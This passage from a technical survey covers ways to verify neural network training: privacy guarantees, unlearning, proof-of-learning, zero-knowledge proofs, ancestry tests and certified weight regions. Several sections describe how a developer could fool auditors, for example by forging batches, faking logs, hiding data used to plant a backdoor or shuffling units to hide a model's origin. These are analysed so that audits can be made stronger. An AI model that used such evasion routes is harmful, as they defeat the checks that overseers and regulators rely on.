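Chang and colleagues also repeated one of the original runs twice with the same seed, so the starting weights and data order were identical. The three resulting sets of models had an average correlation of only 0.844, much closer to the figure for different runs than to the figure for a shared run. Small differences in how the chips calculate are enough to lead to different weights. In claim (b), we wrote the trained weights as A(D, s), as if the data and the seed determined them. In practice, s has to include the randomness of the hardware, which nobody records.

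Researchers who want to compare two training methods can work out how many runs they need. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about five percentage points between runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers. Detecting a gain of five points then takes 16 runs of each method, a gain of three points takes 44, and a gain of two points takes about 99. These numbers fit the usual formula:

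runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) gives a figure of 94 runs for one measure of fairness in speech models, but it estimates the variation from only six runs and describes the figure as very rough.

The error bars usually reported with test scores show only how much a score might change with a different sample of questions, not how much it might change with a different training seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the error from sampling questions was 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between fine-tuning seeds was about twice as large.

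These calculations concern averages, and rare failures are harder to rule out. With five runs, as in the tests by Fraser and colleagues, even zero failures would show only that the failure rate is below 45%, with 95% confidence.

### Differential privacy

Analysis can give much stronger guarantees than testing because it uses what happens at each step of the procedure. The best-known example is differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can depend on any one person's data. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

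Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This δ is separate from the one in claim (b). When M is a training algorithm, its outputs are weights. For example, let S contain all the weights that would reveal some fact about Alice, and suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If training without Alice's record produces such weights with probability 1%, training with her record does so with probability at most 1.11%.

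Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any outcome can change when one record in the dataset changes, so it is a property of a training algorithm, not of a single weight vector. Suppose a dataset has one record, which is 0 or 1, and a model has one weight, w. A noisy algorithm sets w equal to the record with probability 3/4 and to the other value with probability 1/4. Changing the record changes the probability of each outcome by a factor of three, so this algorithm is differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ = 0. A copying algorithm always sets w equal to the record, so anyone who sees w knows the record. Both algorithms can produce w = 1, so that value alone doesn't show whether the algorithm that produced it was differentially private.

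The proof that an algorithm is private comes from its design. Suppose a training step computes a number from the data, and changing one record moves that number by at most Δ. The step then adds random noise z with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|/Δ). Changing one record shifts the center of the output's distribution by at most Δ, so the density at any point changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This argument holds for every possible dataset, and checking it doesn't require training a model.

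DP-SGD, the most widely used private training method, works similarly. At each step, it limits how far any one example can move the weights, then adds noise in proportion to that limit. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so the proof has to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. The noise also makes the model worse, often substantially, according to *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026).

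Differential privacy compares the results of training on two datasets and doesn't require any one model to have a property P, so it isn't a case of claim (b). But it can extend such a claim to new data. If S is the set of all weights that lack P, and training on D produces weights in S with probability 1%, then training on D′ does so with probability at most e^ε × 1% + δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing ten records raises this limit to about 2.7%. Changing 50 records raises it to about 148%, which rules nothing out.

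### Unlearning as a property of the procedure

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted. A company that has already trained a model on that data can either retrain the model without it, which is expensive, or adjust the existing weights to be close to what retraining would have produced. Researchers call both approaches unlearning, though the aim here is to remove the influence of particular records rather than a dangerous ability.

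Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that unlearning can't be defined as closeness to retrained weights, because different data can lead to the same weights. For example, suppose the model f(x) = wx starts at w = 0 and is trained for one step on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1. Training on x = 1 with desired output 2 moves w to 0.2, and so does training on x = 2 with desired output 1. If Alice supplied the first example and asks the company to delete it, the company can leave w at 0.2 and correctly say that training without her data can produce exactly this weight.

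Even a full record of the training run may not show whether the company trained on Alice's data. Suppose the company keeps every checkpoint and the batch of examples it used at each step. For each batch that contains Alice's data, it can search for a batch without her data that would have changed the weights in almost the same way, and record that one instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and show that it works for standard models and datasets. An auditor who repeats a step has to accept small discrepancies caused by rounding, so a forgery with discrepancies that small would pass the audit.

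"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that the only auditable claim a company can make about unlearning is that it used a particular algorithm. An outsider then has to check that the company ran it. The paper compares unlearning to differential privacy, which is also a property of algorithms.

How easily could a company find substitute data? In the toy example, any x and desired output y with xy = 2 will do. There are infinitely many such pairs, but they form a thin curve in the plane. If the auditor accepts small discrepancies, the curve widens into a band whose area is roughly proportional to the tolerance. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that substitutes are similarly rare for linear regression and for networks with one layer. For a much broader class of models, under some assumptions about how smoothly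 they respond to data, they show that the volume of substitutes shrinks at least as fast as

tolerance^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in one example and r depends on the model. In linear regression, r = 2. With d = 100, making the tolerance ten times smaller would then make this bound 10⁴⁹ times smaller.

The chance of drawing a substitute at random is therefore tiny under ordinary data distributions. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would have to use very unusual examples, which an auditor could in principle detect with statistical tests. They also discuss earlier experiments in which forged batches usually caused larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training did.

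This makes forging look much riskier for a dishonest company, although a company that searches for substitutes has better odds than one that draws them at random. The definition based on weights still fails, because even one substitute makes the same weights compatible with both histories. The statistical tests also need the batches, so the auditor still checks a record of the run, as Thudi and colleagues recommend.

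### Every model that slightly different data could produce

Another way to analyze a procedure is to bound all the weights it could reach if someone changed part of the data. Sosnin and colleagues start with a dataset D and a set of permitted changes, such as replacing up to k examples with anything. They try to prove that P holds for every model that training on a changed dataset could produce. There are too many datasets to try each one, so they apply interval bound propagation to training, computing a range for each weight and updating it at every step.

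Suppose a model has a single weight, b, and outputs b for every input. Its ten training examples all have a desired output of 0.4. Training starts at b = 0 and takes two gradient descent steps on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.5. Training limits each example's gradient, b minus the desired output, to the range from −1 to 1. With the original data, b moves to 0.2 and then to 0.3.

Now suppose someone may replace one of the ten examples:

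1. In the first step, the nine original examples each have a gradient of −0.4, and the new one has a gradient between −1 and 1. The average is between −0.46 and −0.26, so b ends up between 0.13 and 0.23.
2. In the second step, the nine gradients are between −0.27 and −0.17. The same calculation puts b between 0.156 and 0.402.

If the specification is that the output never exceeds 0.5, we have proved it for every possible replacement.

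The true range after two steps is narrower, about 0.20 to 0.36. The computed interval is wider because it doesn't account for how a higher b's gradient pulls it back down. This extra width tends to grow with every step. More precise methods reduce it but need much more computation.

The guarantee is also narrower than (b) in that it assumes the same starting weights, order of examples and training settings throughout. It covers changes in the data for one seed, and a new seed needs a new calculation. Sosnin and colleagues note that they could relax these assumptions, but that this would require more computation and give looser bounds. The ranges cover only the permitted changes to the data, whereas a guarantee about later fine-tuning must allow for updates from data nobody has seen.

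These ranges provide a different way to handle deletion requests. If a model's answer to some question is the same for all weights that training could reach with up to k examples removed, then retraining without Alice's example would not change that answer. This claim is about the model's behavior, so it doesn't require deciding which weights count as "unlearned".

Ghitu and Wicker use the ranges to protect privacy. A narrow range means one record can't move the weights far, so the algorithm can add less noise. When they required strong privacy, their method clearly outperformed DP-SGD with matched training settings on handwritten digits and film reviews. But it works for fewer kinds of model than DP-SGD does.

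### From reachable weights to performance on new data

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used the same ranges to bound how well an algorithm does on new examples. They study the generalization gap, which is a model's average loss on new examples minus its average loss on its training set. Averaging this gap over random training sets and adding the average training loss gives the algorithm risk for a fixed seed.

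Their method starts from one observed training set of n examples:

1. For several values of k, compute ranges that contain all the weights reachable by replacing up to k examples. One of these values is n, which allows every example to change.
2. Use the ranges to bound U_k, the most that one more replacement could change the loss on a new example, on average, after up to k earlier replacements.
3. Let B be the largest value of U_k × e^(−βk). Here β is a number that the researchers choose, and it makes datasets count less the more they differ from the observed one.
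4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average generalization gap is then at most B × e^(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

With β = 1/√n and δ = 5%, the last factor is about 3.9, whatever the size of the training set. If B is 0.01, for instance, the average gap is at most 0.039. (Estimating the averages in step 2 from a sample of new examples adds a further small chance of failure.)

Luo and Barber's theorem applies only to tests that treat the algorithm as a black box, so this doesn't contradict it. The calculation here follows the algorithm's steps and accounts for examples that aren't in the observed data. For the contrived algorithm, it would show that replacing a single example can ruin the model, so the bound would correctly be useless.

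In the experiments, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier sound bounds, but they became looser for deeper networks, and long training can make them vacuous. In the largest experiments, the researchers trained only a small classifier that detected hate speech from a language model's output. They kept the language model's weights fixed. The guarantee covers an average over training sets, so a model trained on one particular set can do worse than the bound.

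## Can anyone prove which training run produced a given set of weights?

A guarantee about a training procedure helps the user of a model only if that procedure produced the model. A company could prove that its training method is differentially private, then release a model trained without any privacy protection. The proof would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the released model. Users therefore also need evidence that links the released weights to the training run the guarantee covers.

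Repeating a training run to check whether the weights have the same hash takes as much computation as the original run, and the hashes will almost certainly differ. Chang and colleagues got different weights when they repeated a run with the same seed, because of small differences in how the chips calculated.

### Rerunning parts of a logged run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking the run in pieces. During training, the developer records the weights at regular intervals, the examples in each batch, a hash of those examples and settings such as the learning rate. An auditor later goes through this log:

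1. Test whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution the developer names.
2. In each pass through the data, find the largest changes between neighboring checkpoints.
3. Load the checkpoint before each of these changes and rerun the recorded steps.
4. Accept the log if every result is within a set distance of the next recorded checkpoint.

Honest training tends to move the weights in small steps, so a large jump is a good place to look for a shortcut. If the log has ten checkpoints per pass and the auditor reruns one segment per pass, the check takes about a tenth of the compute used for training.

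The auditor can't demand an exact match in step 4, because each training step adds new rounding errors to weights that already differ slightly. Jia and colleagues measured this drift on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed the error as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating any single step gave an error of about 0.1%. Repeating the entire run with the same starting weights and batches gave 95.5%, so the repeat ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this to 56.9%, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. On a larger network, they didn't reduce the error. The segments therefore have to be short enough that the tolerance can exceed the drift and still be far below the distance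 between unrelated models.

Many runs start from an existing model instead of random weights. For these runs, Jia and colleagues also require a log for the existing model and for any model it started from. Otherwise, someone could steal a model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random initialization. Each additional log lowers the chance that an honest chain passes. If each honest log passes 99% of the time, a chain of ten passes about 90% of the time.

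The tolerance also makes forgery possible. Jia and colleagues argued that a forger who works backward from the final weights needs at least as much computation as training does. But *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports that later papers demonstrated false logs that passed the original check.

### Asking for the original transcript

Proof-of-learning was designed to settle who owns a model, so it only has to stop forgers who want to spend less than the real owner did. A developer who hides forbidden training data from a regulator is harder to stop, because they can edit the true log and may be willing to pay for a second training run to make the false one convincing.

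Shavit wanted governments to be able to check whether large training runs follow the rules, so he defined a stricter requirement, *proof-of-training-transcript*. A transcript consists of the settings, the training data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. The auditor should reject any transcript whose data or settings differ substantially from those of the original, even if it seems to lead to the same weights. Shavit had no method that provably achieves this and left finding one as an open problem.

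He did propose a way to tie transcripts to what the chips actually did:

1. At the start of a run, the chip's built-in software logs a hash of the planned data and settings.
2. At random moments, it copies the part of the weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It also saves a hash of this copy where the developer can't change it.
3. Inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and read the hashes.
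4. For each hash, the developer must supply the matching weights and a transcript that accounts for them.

If the developer could predict when the snapshots will happen, they could swap in harmless weights just before each one. The hash in step 1 makes it hard to invent a transcript afterward, since nobody knows at the start which weights the snapshots will capture.

The number of inspections needed depends on the size of the run. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, and each takes a snapshot about every ten days. With a threshold of about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, Shavit calculates that 771 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within a month of its end. This assumes the run uses at least twice the threshold.

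The plan doesn't cover small runs. Shavit notes that people can fine-tune existing models on consumer graphics cards, which the plan leaves unmonitored. So at best, the snapshots could document the large run at the start of a lineage, but not most of the changes that follow.

### Testing a transcript with the model's memory

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for false transcripts. The main one relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint with weights W, they define

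memorization(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Memorization of a piece of training data is typically highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, and then fades. So if a transcript places some data just before checkpoint 7, memorization of that data should peak there. The auditor can test this on a 1% sample of the data without retraining anything.

A second tool fixes the order of the data. The developer hashes all the examples together with a random number of their choice and uses the result as the seed for both the starting weights and the data order. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order. This makes it hard to design fake data that steers training toward weights the developer already has, because the developer must choose the data before knowing the order or the weights at each step.

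The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints. The memorization effect also appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models, and it was clearer at one billion weights than at 70 million. The new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any segments the auditor reruns. They exposed three false transcripts: one that joined two separate runs, one that had invented checkpoints between two real ones, and one that listed data the model had never seen.

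Undeclared data is harder to catch because the auditor can't test whether the model memorized examples that the developer kept secret. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to one training segment, rerunning that segment revealed the difference, but an auditor has to choose which segments to rerun. Rerunning three of 18 segments at random would catch at least one falsified segment about 90% of the time if the developer falsified nine, but only 17% of the time if the developer falsified one. An unusually large weight change can point to a falsified segment, but the developer can hide that change by skipping some of the declared data.

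Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions to the training data, such as the examples needed to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which many developers use to shape how a language model behaves, because the data don't exist until training is under way. And the auditor needs to see the training data and the weights, which companies usually want to keep secret.

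### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer publishes commitments to the dataset and starting weights. A commitment fixes a piece of data, as a hash does, but also hides it.
2. For each training step, the developer proves that applying the stated update rule to a batch from the committed data turns the old weights into the new ones. The developer also publishes a commitment to the new weights.
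3. The developer combines the proofs for all the steps into one short proof, in which each step starts from the weights where the previous step ended.

The sumcheck protocol, one common way to cover a long calculation with a short proof, tests the calculation at random points. Suppose a developer claims that four hidden numbers (3, 1, 4 and 5) add up to 13. The formula g(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y + 3xy gives these numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

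1. The developer adds g(x, 0) and g(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 5x. The auditor checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 13, then picks a random number, say 7. At x = 7 the value is 39.
2. The developer sends g(7, y), which is 10 + 19y. The auditor checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 39, then picks another random number, say 5. At y = 5 the value is 105.
3. The auditor checks that g(7, 5) is 105. The developer supplies this value with a proof that it fits the commitment.

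A developer who claimed 14 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line gives a wrong value at the auditor's random number unless that number is where they cross. Real systems choose from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so a false line practically never passes. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. Random masks keep the messages from revealing the data. The method suits training well because training consists largely of matrix multiplications, which are sums of products.

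These proofs are slow to create. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the resources that earlier systems need. The largest model in the comparison is an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. A system called Kaizen takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for that model. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps, like ResNet-20's, would take more than two years to prove.

Fine-tuning can take much less computation to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Proving one step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Proving 10,000 steps at rank 8 would take about 47 hours, though several machines can share the work. Checking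 the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

The proof allows for small errors because it approximates some functions and uses fixed-point numbers in place of real numbers. The fine-tuned models were also 2% to 3% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. The proof includes only a hash of the original model, so it covers the fine-tuning but doesn't show how the original model was trained.

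Even a perfect proof of training doesn't show how many other runs the developer tried, and a guarantee for a single run doesn't carry over to the best of 100. Choi and colleagues deliberately let developers choose a random number so that they can run several experiments. An auditor could choose that number instead to prevent developers from picking the best result.

### A dataset proof that skips the training

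Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to prove which dataset a model learned from without proving any training steps. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset. The provider fine-tunes a model on the data and subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get the change ΔW. For each layer, the provider then computes a number

B = ΔW · v

where v is a list of random-looking numbers derived from secret values linked to the signed description. The proof shows that the signature is valid, that ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights and that B is correct. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 800 medical questions, the proof reportedly took about 1.5 seconds on a laptop. This figure needs caution, since the paper gives the same timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers as for one, two and three datasets.

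Namazi and colleagues claim that the model could not have reached its weights without exposure to the authorized data. The equations don't support this, because they hold for any ΔW. A provider could train on different data, compute B from the resulting weights and pass every check. The formal security argument rules out forged signatures and false arithmetic, but a provider can cheat this way without either. The proof takes much less computation than Kaizen's because it leaves out the step that connects the data to the weights.

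### zkLLMPoT proves a score

The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the system proves how a finished model scores. An audit has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on a set of texts, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts and reveals them.
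4. The developer computes the score and proves that the committed weights produce it on those texts.

This order prevents the developer from training on the test. The proof covers one pass through the model, so the compute it needs doesn't depend on how long training took.

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. For the smaller models, the commitment takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the developer can reuse it in later audits. These times are for a single text of 512 tokens. They are sums of estimates for separate operations, based on measurements with artificial inputs, so a complete proof on a real model could take longer.

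The result is a claim of form (a), P(θ₀), where P means "the loss on these texts is within this range". The claim would be just as valid if the developer had stolen the weights or trained them on forbidden data. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance. The proof system works with whole numbers, so θ₀ here is a quantized copy of the weights, and the score may not hold for the original.

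### Training inside attested hardware

Trusted hardware can link a training run to a weights file more directly. An enclave could hash the training code, data and starting weights, run the training, and sign those hashes along with a hash of the final weights. Nobody would have to rerun the training, so hardware noise would not matter. This extends Schnabl and colleagues' attested quantization step to training.

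Akgül and colleagues tested a limited version, in which the enclave contained the program that selects the data and sets up the training. This made the run 3% to 6% slower. But the gradient computation stayed outside the enclave, so the enclave's signature covered only the program and settings, and the zero-knowledge proof had to cover the arithmetic. The result therefore doesn't show how much slower it would be to train a large model entirely inside enclaves.

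Attestation is also weaker when the developer owns the machines. Shavit points out that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so he wants inspectors to look for signs of tampering. If the developer rents the hardware, the company that owns it would have to help with such an attack, but users then have to trust that company.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

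If nobody kept a log, comparing two models' weights may still show that the models are related, because a lightly fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent. But the distance between the weights can't show that two models came from the same training recipe, since the repeated ResNet-20 run ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model.

The order of the hidden units provides a more precise test. Ordinary training starts from random weights and treats all the units in a layer alike, so if two models were trained independently, every order of the first model's units is equally likely to match the second model best. But fine-tuning normally keeps the parent's order.

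A permutation test can indicate whether two models are related. A layer with four hidden units, for example, has 24 possible orders. We try each order of the first model's units and measure how similar the layer is to the second model's. If the models are unrelated, the order in the file gives the best match with a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. Larger layers have too many orders to try, but we can compare the order in the file with 999 random ones. If it gives a better match than all of them, the models are probably related, because the chance of this happening with unrelated models is at most 1 in 1,000.

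A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is low for a dispute over two models but high for a search across many. Comparing one model with 3.27 million unrelated ones, about the number on Hugging Face, would produce around 3,300 false matches. At a rate of one in a billion, the expected number would be 0.003.

There is no such general limit on how often the test misses related models. That rate depends on how far later training moved the weights, and someone can hide a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units, which doesn't change what the model computes. The tester could first search for the order of units that best matches the other model, but the simple calculation of the false-alarm rate would then no longer apply. The test would also usually miss a distilled student, since the student inherits no weights.

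A match also doesn't show which model came first. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent would match each other, although neither descends from the other. Other tests compare models' outputs and can work without access to the weights, but Akgül and colleagues think these tests show only that a relationship is plausible.

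## Can one proof cover many future updates?

Knowing which model a new version came from doesn't show whether it kept that model's properties. A developer can check each new version separately, or prove P once for a whole region of weights and release only models inside it. The second option relies on a claim of form (d).

### A region where every model meets the specification

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed a method for this. They use a score φ(θ, x, y) for how badly the model with weights θ handles an input x whose correct answer is y. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate. An update mechanism M takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. It is a *δ-safe update mechanism* if, for every D′,

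E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

Here E is the average over inputs from the original task, and δ is the highest error rate the developer will accept. The definition doesn't require the updated model to do well on D′, because someone could choose D′ maliciously.

A *locally invariant domain* is a connected region of weight space that contains θ and in which every weight vector provably keeps the error rate at or below δ. A developer who has such a region can run any training algorithm on any data and then project the result, which means moving it to the nearest point in the region. Projection makes the whole procedure δ-safe. If the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, projection only requires moving each weight that is outside its limits to the nearer limit.

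The toy model f(x) = wx + b, with w = 0.66 and b = 0.26, already has such a box. Its output stays within the limit of 0.95 if neither weight moves by more than 0.015, so w can range from 0.645 to 0.675 and b from 0.245 to 0.275. Rounding to one decimal gives 0.7 and 0.3, which are both outside the box. Projection moves them back to 0.675 and 0.275, which brings the output back within the limit but undoes the rounding. No one-decimal number lies between 0.645 and 0.675, so a developer who wants to store w to one decimal needs a different box.

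Projection can also undo much of what fine-tuning achieves. The earlier training step, which aimed for an output of 0.9 at x = 0.5, raised the output there from 0.59 to 0.67, but projection lowers it to 0.61. The model with w = 0 and b = 0.9 fits the new example perfectly and stays under the limit, but no safe box contains both this model and the original, because the box would also contain w = 0.66 and b = 0.9, which gives outputs up to 1.56. Boxes are easy to compute with, but they leave out many safe models. The framework also allows slanted regions (zonotopes), which could include more of them.

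### Intervals over weights

To certify a box, we can use interval bound propagation with a fixed input and a range for each weight. Suppose the input is 1 and the first layer computes h = ReLU(w × 1), with w between 0.9 and 1.1. The second layer computes a score for label A, v₁h, and a score for label B, v₂h. If v₁ is between 1.9 and 2.1 and v₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, then:

- h is between 0.9 and 1.1.
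- The score for A is at least 1.9 × 0.9 = 1.71.
- The score for B is at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

Every model in this box therefore chooses A, with a margin of at least 0.50. Repeating the calculation for many labeled examples gives the share on which every model in the box chooses the correct label. No model in the box can have accuracy below that share on those examples. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the calculation takes at most four times as much computing as running the network normally.

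The true lowest margin in the example is 0.72. Plain intervals give a looser bound because they don't account for both scores using the same h. Weights in the early layers affect almost everything that follows, so even narrow ranges for them can make the final bounds useless.

### Searching for a useful box

The method searches for the largest box it can certify. It tries to maximize

size of the box + λ × (δ − bound on the error rate)

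where λ is a penalty that the search adjusts as it goes. If the bound exceeds δ, λ rises and the box shrinks. If the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gives the search no direction to follow, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace it with the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. They then certify the finished box using actual accuracy.

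The largest box is often not the most useful. In a search of 1,000 steps, the box kept growing, but the boxes that best allowed the model to learn a second task came early. Later growth seemed to go mainly to weights with little effect on the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task had very narrow ranges. The researchers therefore save boxes during the search so that the developer can later choose the one that suits the update. In the toy model, for example, we could give the whole margin of 0.03 to b and none to w. After projection, the fine-tuned model would output 0.620 at x = 0.5 instead of 0.6125.

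### From test points to new inputs

A box's guaranteed accuracy on a sample of test points may be higher than on all inputs. If a developer fixes the box and then draws N new test points, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − β,

true error rate ≤ bound on the sample + √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

With 10,000 points and 95% confidence, the correction is about 1.2 percentage points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires 91.2% on the sample. With 1,000 points, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. The same correction covers every model in the box, because a point counts as correct only if all of them classify it correctly. The guarantee therefore holds even if someone looks at the test points and picks the worst model in the box.

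But Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the test points weren't used to choose the box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe using data held out from training, yet their published algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for the search, and it reuses the search points for the final certificate. The search adjusts two limits for every weight to suit those points, so the box may do better on them than on new ones. The certificate is then valid for those points, but the inequality doesn't extend it to new inputs.

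A developer can fix this by searching with one set of points and certifying with another. If they certify several boxes and want the option of using any of them, the correction has to be larger. One experiment is set to save a box every 20 steps of a 200-step search, which gives ten boxes. With 10,000 points, the correction rises to 1.6 percentage points for all ten to be valid with 95% confidence.

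### What the experiments achieved

The first experiments concern continual learning, in which a model learns several tasks in turn and tends to forget the earlier ones. Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs and treats each pair as a task. In the easiest version, the model is given the pair each image belongs to. In another, it only separates odd digits from even ones, and in the hardest, it chooses among all the digits so far. After each task, the researchers compute a box for that task and keep only the part that overlaps with the earlier boxes.

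In 100 runs with a small network, the method performed about as well as standard methods, which offer no guarantee. In the two harder versions, every method's average accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew.

Staying inside the box can make learning much harder. In a test of the hardest version with only two tasks, the model's accuracy on the second task was 20%. When the search also had some data from the second task, the best setting, which held 82.5% of the weights fixed, raised this to 73%. Without such data, the best setting reached 39%. These are averages over 15 runs, which varied widely. A wrong guess about the next task makes the box less useful, but the certificate still holds for every model in it.

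Another variant keeps up to 15,000 examples from earlier tasks and uses them to compute a new box around the current weights when the old one becomes too restrictive. This greatly improved accuracy in the hardest version. However, each new box needs its own proof, so the original proof no longer covers the later models.

Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with this method and 16 seconds without it. The search for the box accounted for 13 of the extra 27 seconds.

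Split-CIFAR10 uses photographs of ten kinds of object. The researchers trained an 18-layer network on the first task, then updated only its last layer (according to the main text) or a small classifier on top of it (according to the appendix). In the version that separates animals from other objects, their method was consistently more accurate than the standard methods. Its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy the standard methods achieved in practice.

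In the language experiments, the researchers took existing models that turn a text into a list of numbers and trained a single layer on top to detect hate speech in one collection of comments. They computed boxes for this layer, then updated it on five other collections, such as posts from Twitter. The updates kept a meaningful guarantee for the original collection but sometimes gave slightly lower accuracy on the new one. In a similar experiment, a classifier of positive, neutral and negative texts learned from English first and then from other languages. It did about as well as a standard method without guarantees, and occasionally better. The comparisons are rough because the standard method used only one of the underlying language models in each experiment.

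The language models never changed in these experiments, so the list of numbers for each text stayed fixed. Each score was therefore a weighted sum of known numbers, for which interval bounds are exact. This probably helped make the guarantees useful, but it would not help with updates to the deeper layers.

### What the box leaves out

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks. The search therefore gives the early layers very narrow ranges, and in a deep enough network those layers can hardly change. This is a particular problem for quantization, which usually rounds weights throughout the network, because ranges this narrow may exclude every quantized version of the model.

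In all these experiments, the specification is accuracy on a known task. A guarantee of 90% accuracy permits an update that makes the model wrong on up to 10% of inputs, which could be the comments that contain a secret phrase. The guarantee also doesn't cover inputs unlike those of the original task. The researchers suggest that a developer could use such boxes to let customers fine-tune a language model without weakening its safeguards. This would first require a measurable specification of the safeguards and useful bounds for a much larger network.

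The guarantee also fails if the person who makes the update skips the projection. If the weights are public, anyone can detect this by comparing each weight with its limits. If they are secret, a zero-knowledge proof might help. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only in a permitted way, without revealing the weights. The permitted change can be small in total size, affect only a few weights or have a simple structure (low rank), as in LoRA. But such a check guarantees P only if P has been proved for the whole region of permitted weights. In the toy model, changing just one weight, b, from 0.26 to 0.9 breaks the limit.

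### InterContiNet

An earlier method, InterContiNet, also uses boxes of weights. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) train a model on one task, then shrink a box from the largest allowed size until even the worst model inside it gets a chosen share of the examples right. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one, so the guarantee for earlier tasks still holds.

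In one experiment, the model reached 95.3% accuracy on the first task. With the threshold set to 95% of that, its accuracy was guaranteed to stay above about 90.5% during later training. With the threshold set to only 5%, accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90%. Actual accuracy can therefore be far higher than the guaranteed minimum, but the guarantee doesn't prevent a later update from lowering it to that minimum.

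On the easiest version of Split-MNIST, InterContiNet averaged 98.9% accuracy after all five tasks, compared with 99.7% for a model trained on all the data at once. On the hardest version, it averaged 40.7%, compared with 98.5%. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they computed their guarantees on the training set, so they may not hold for new data. The method also can't handle batch normalization, a common kind of layer that rescales its inputs using running averages. Later training changes those averages in ways that a box of weights doesn't limit.

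The main difference between the two methods is that InterContiNet searches for any box that meets the threshold, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a large one. They report that InterContiNet's boxes often collapse and that its experiments needed learning rates from 10⁻²⁰ to 1,000. In their timing test, InterContiNet took 70 seconds and their own method took 43.

### Reusing an old proof

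Instead of proving P for every future update, a developer can try to make each new check faster. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse the work from branch and bound, the method that splits a verification problem into cases. Their program, IVAN, works as follows:

1. Verify the original network and record every split.
2. Remove the splits that did little to improve the bounds.
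3. Start the check of the changed network with the remaining cases, and split them further where necessary.

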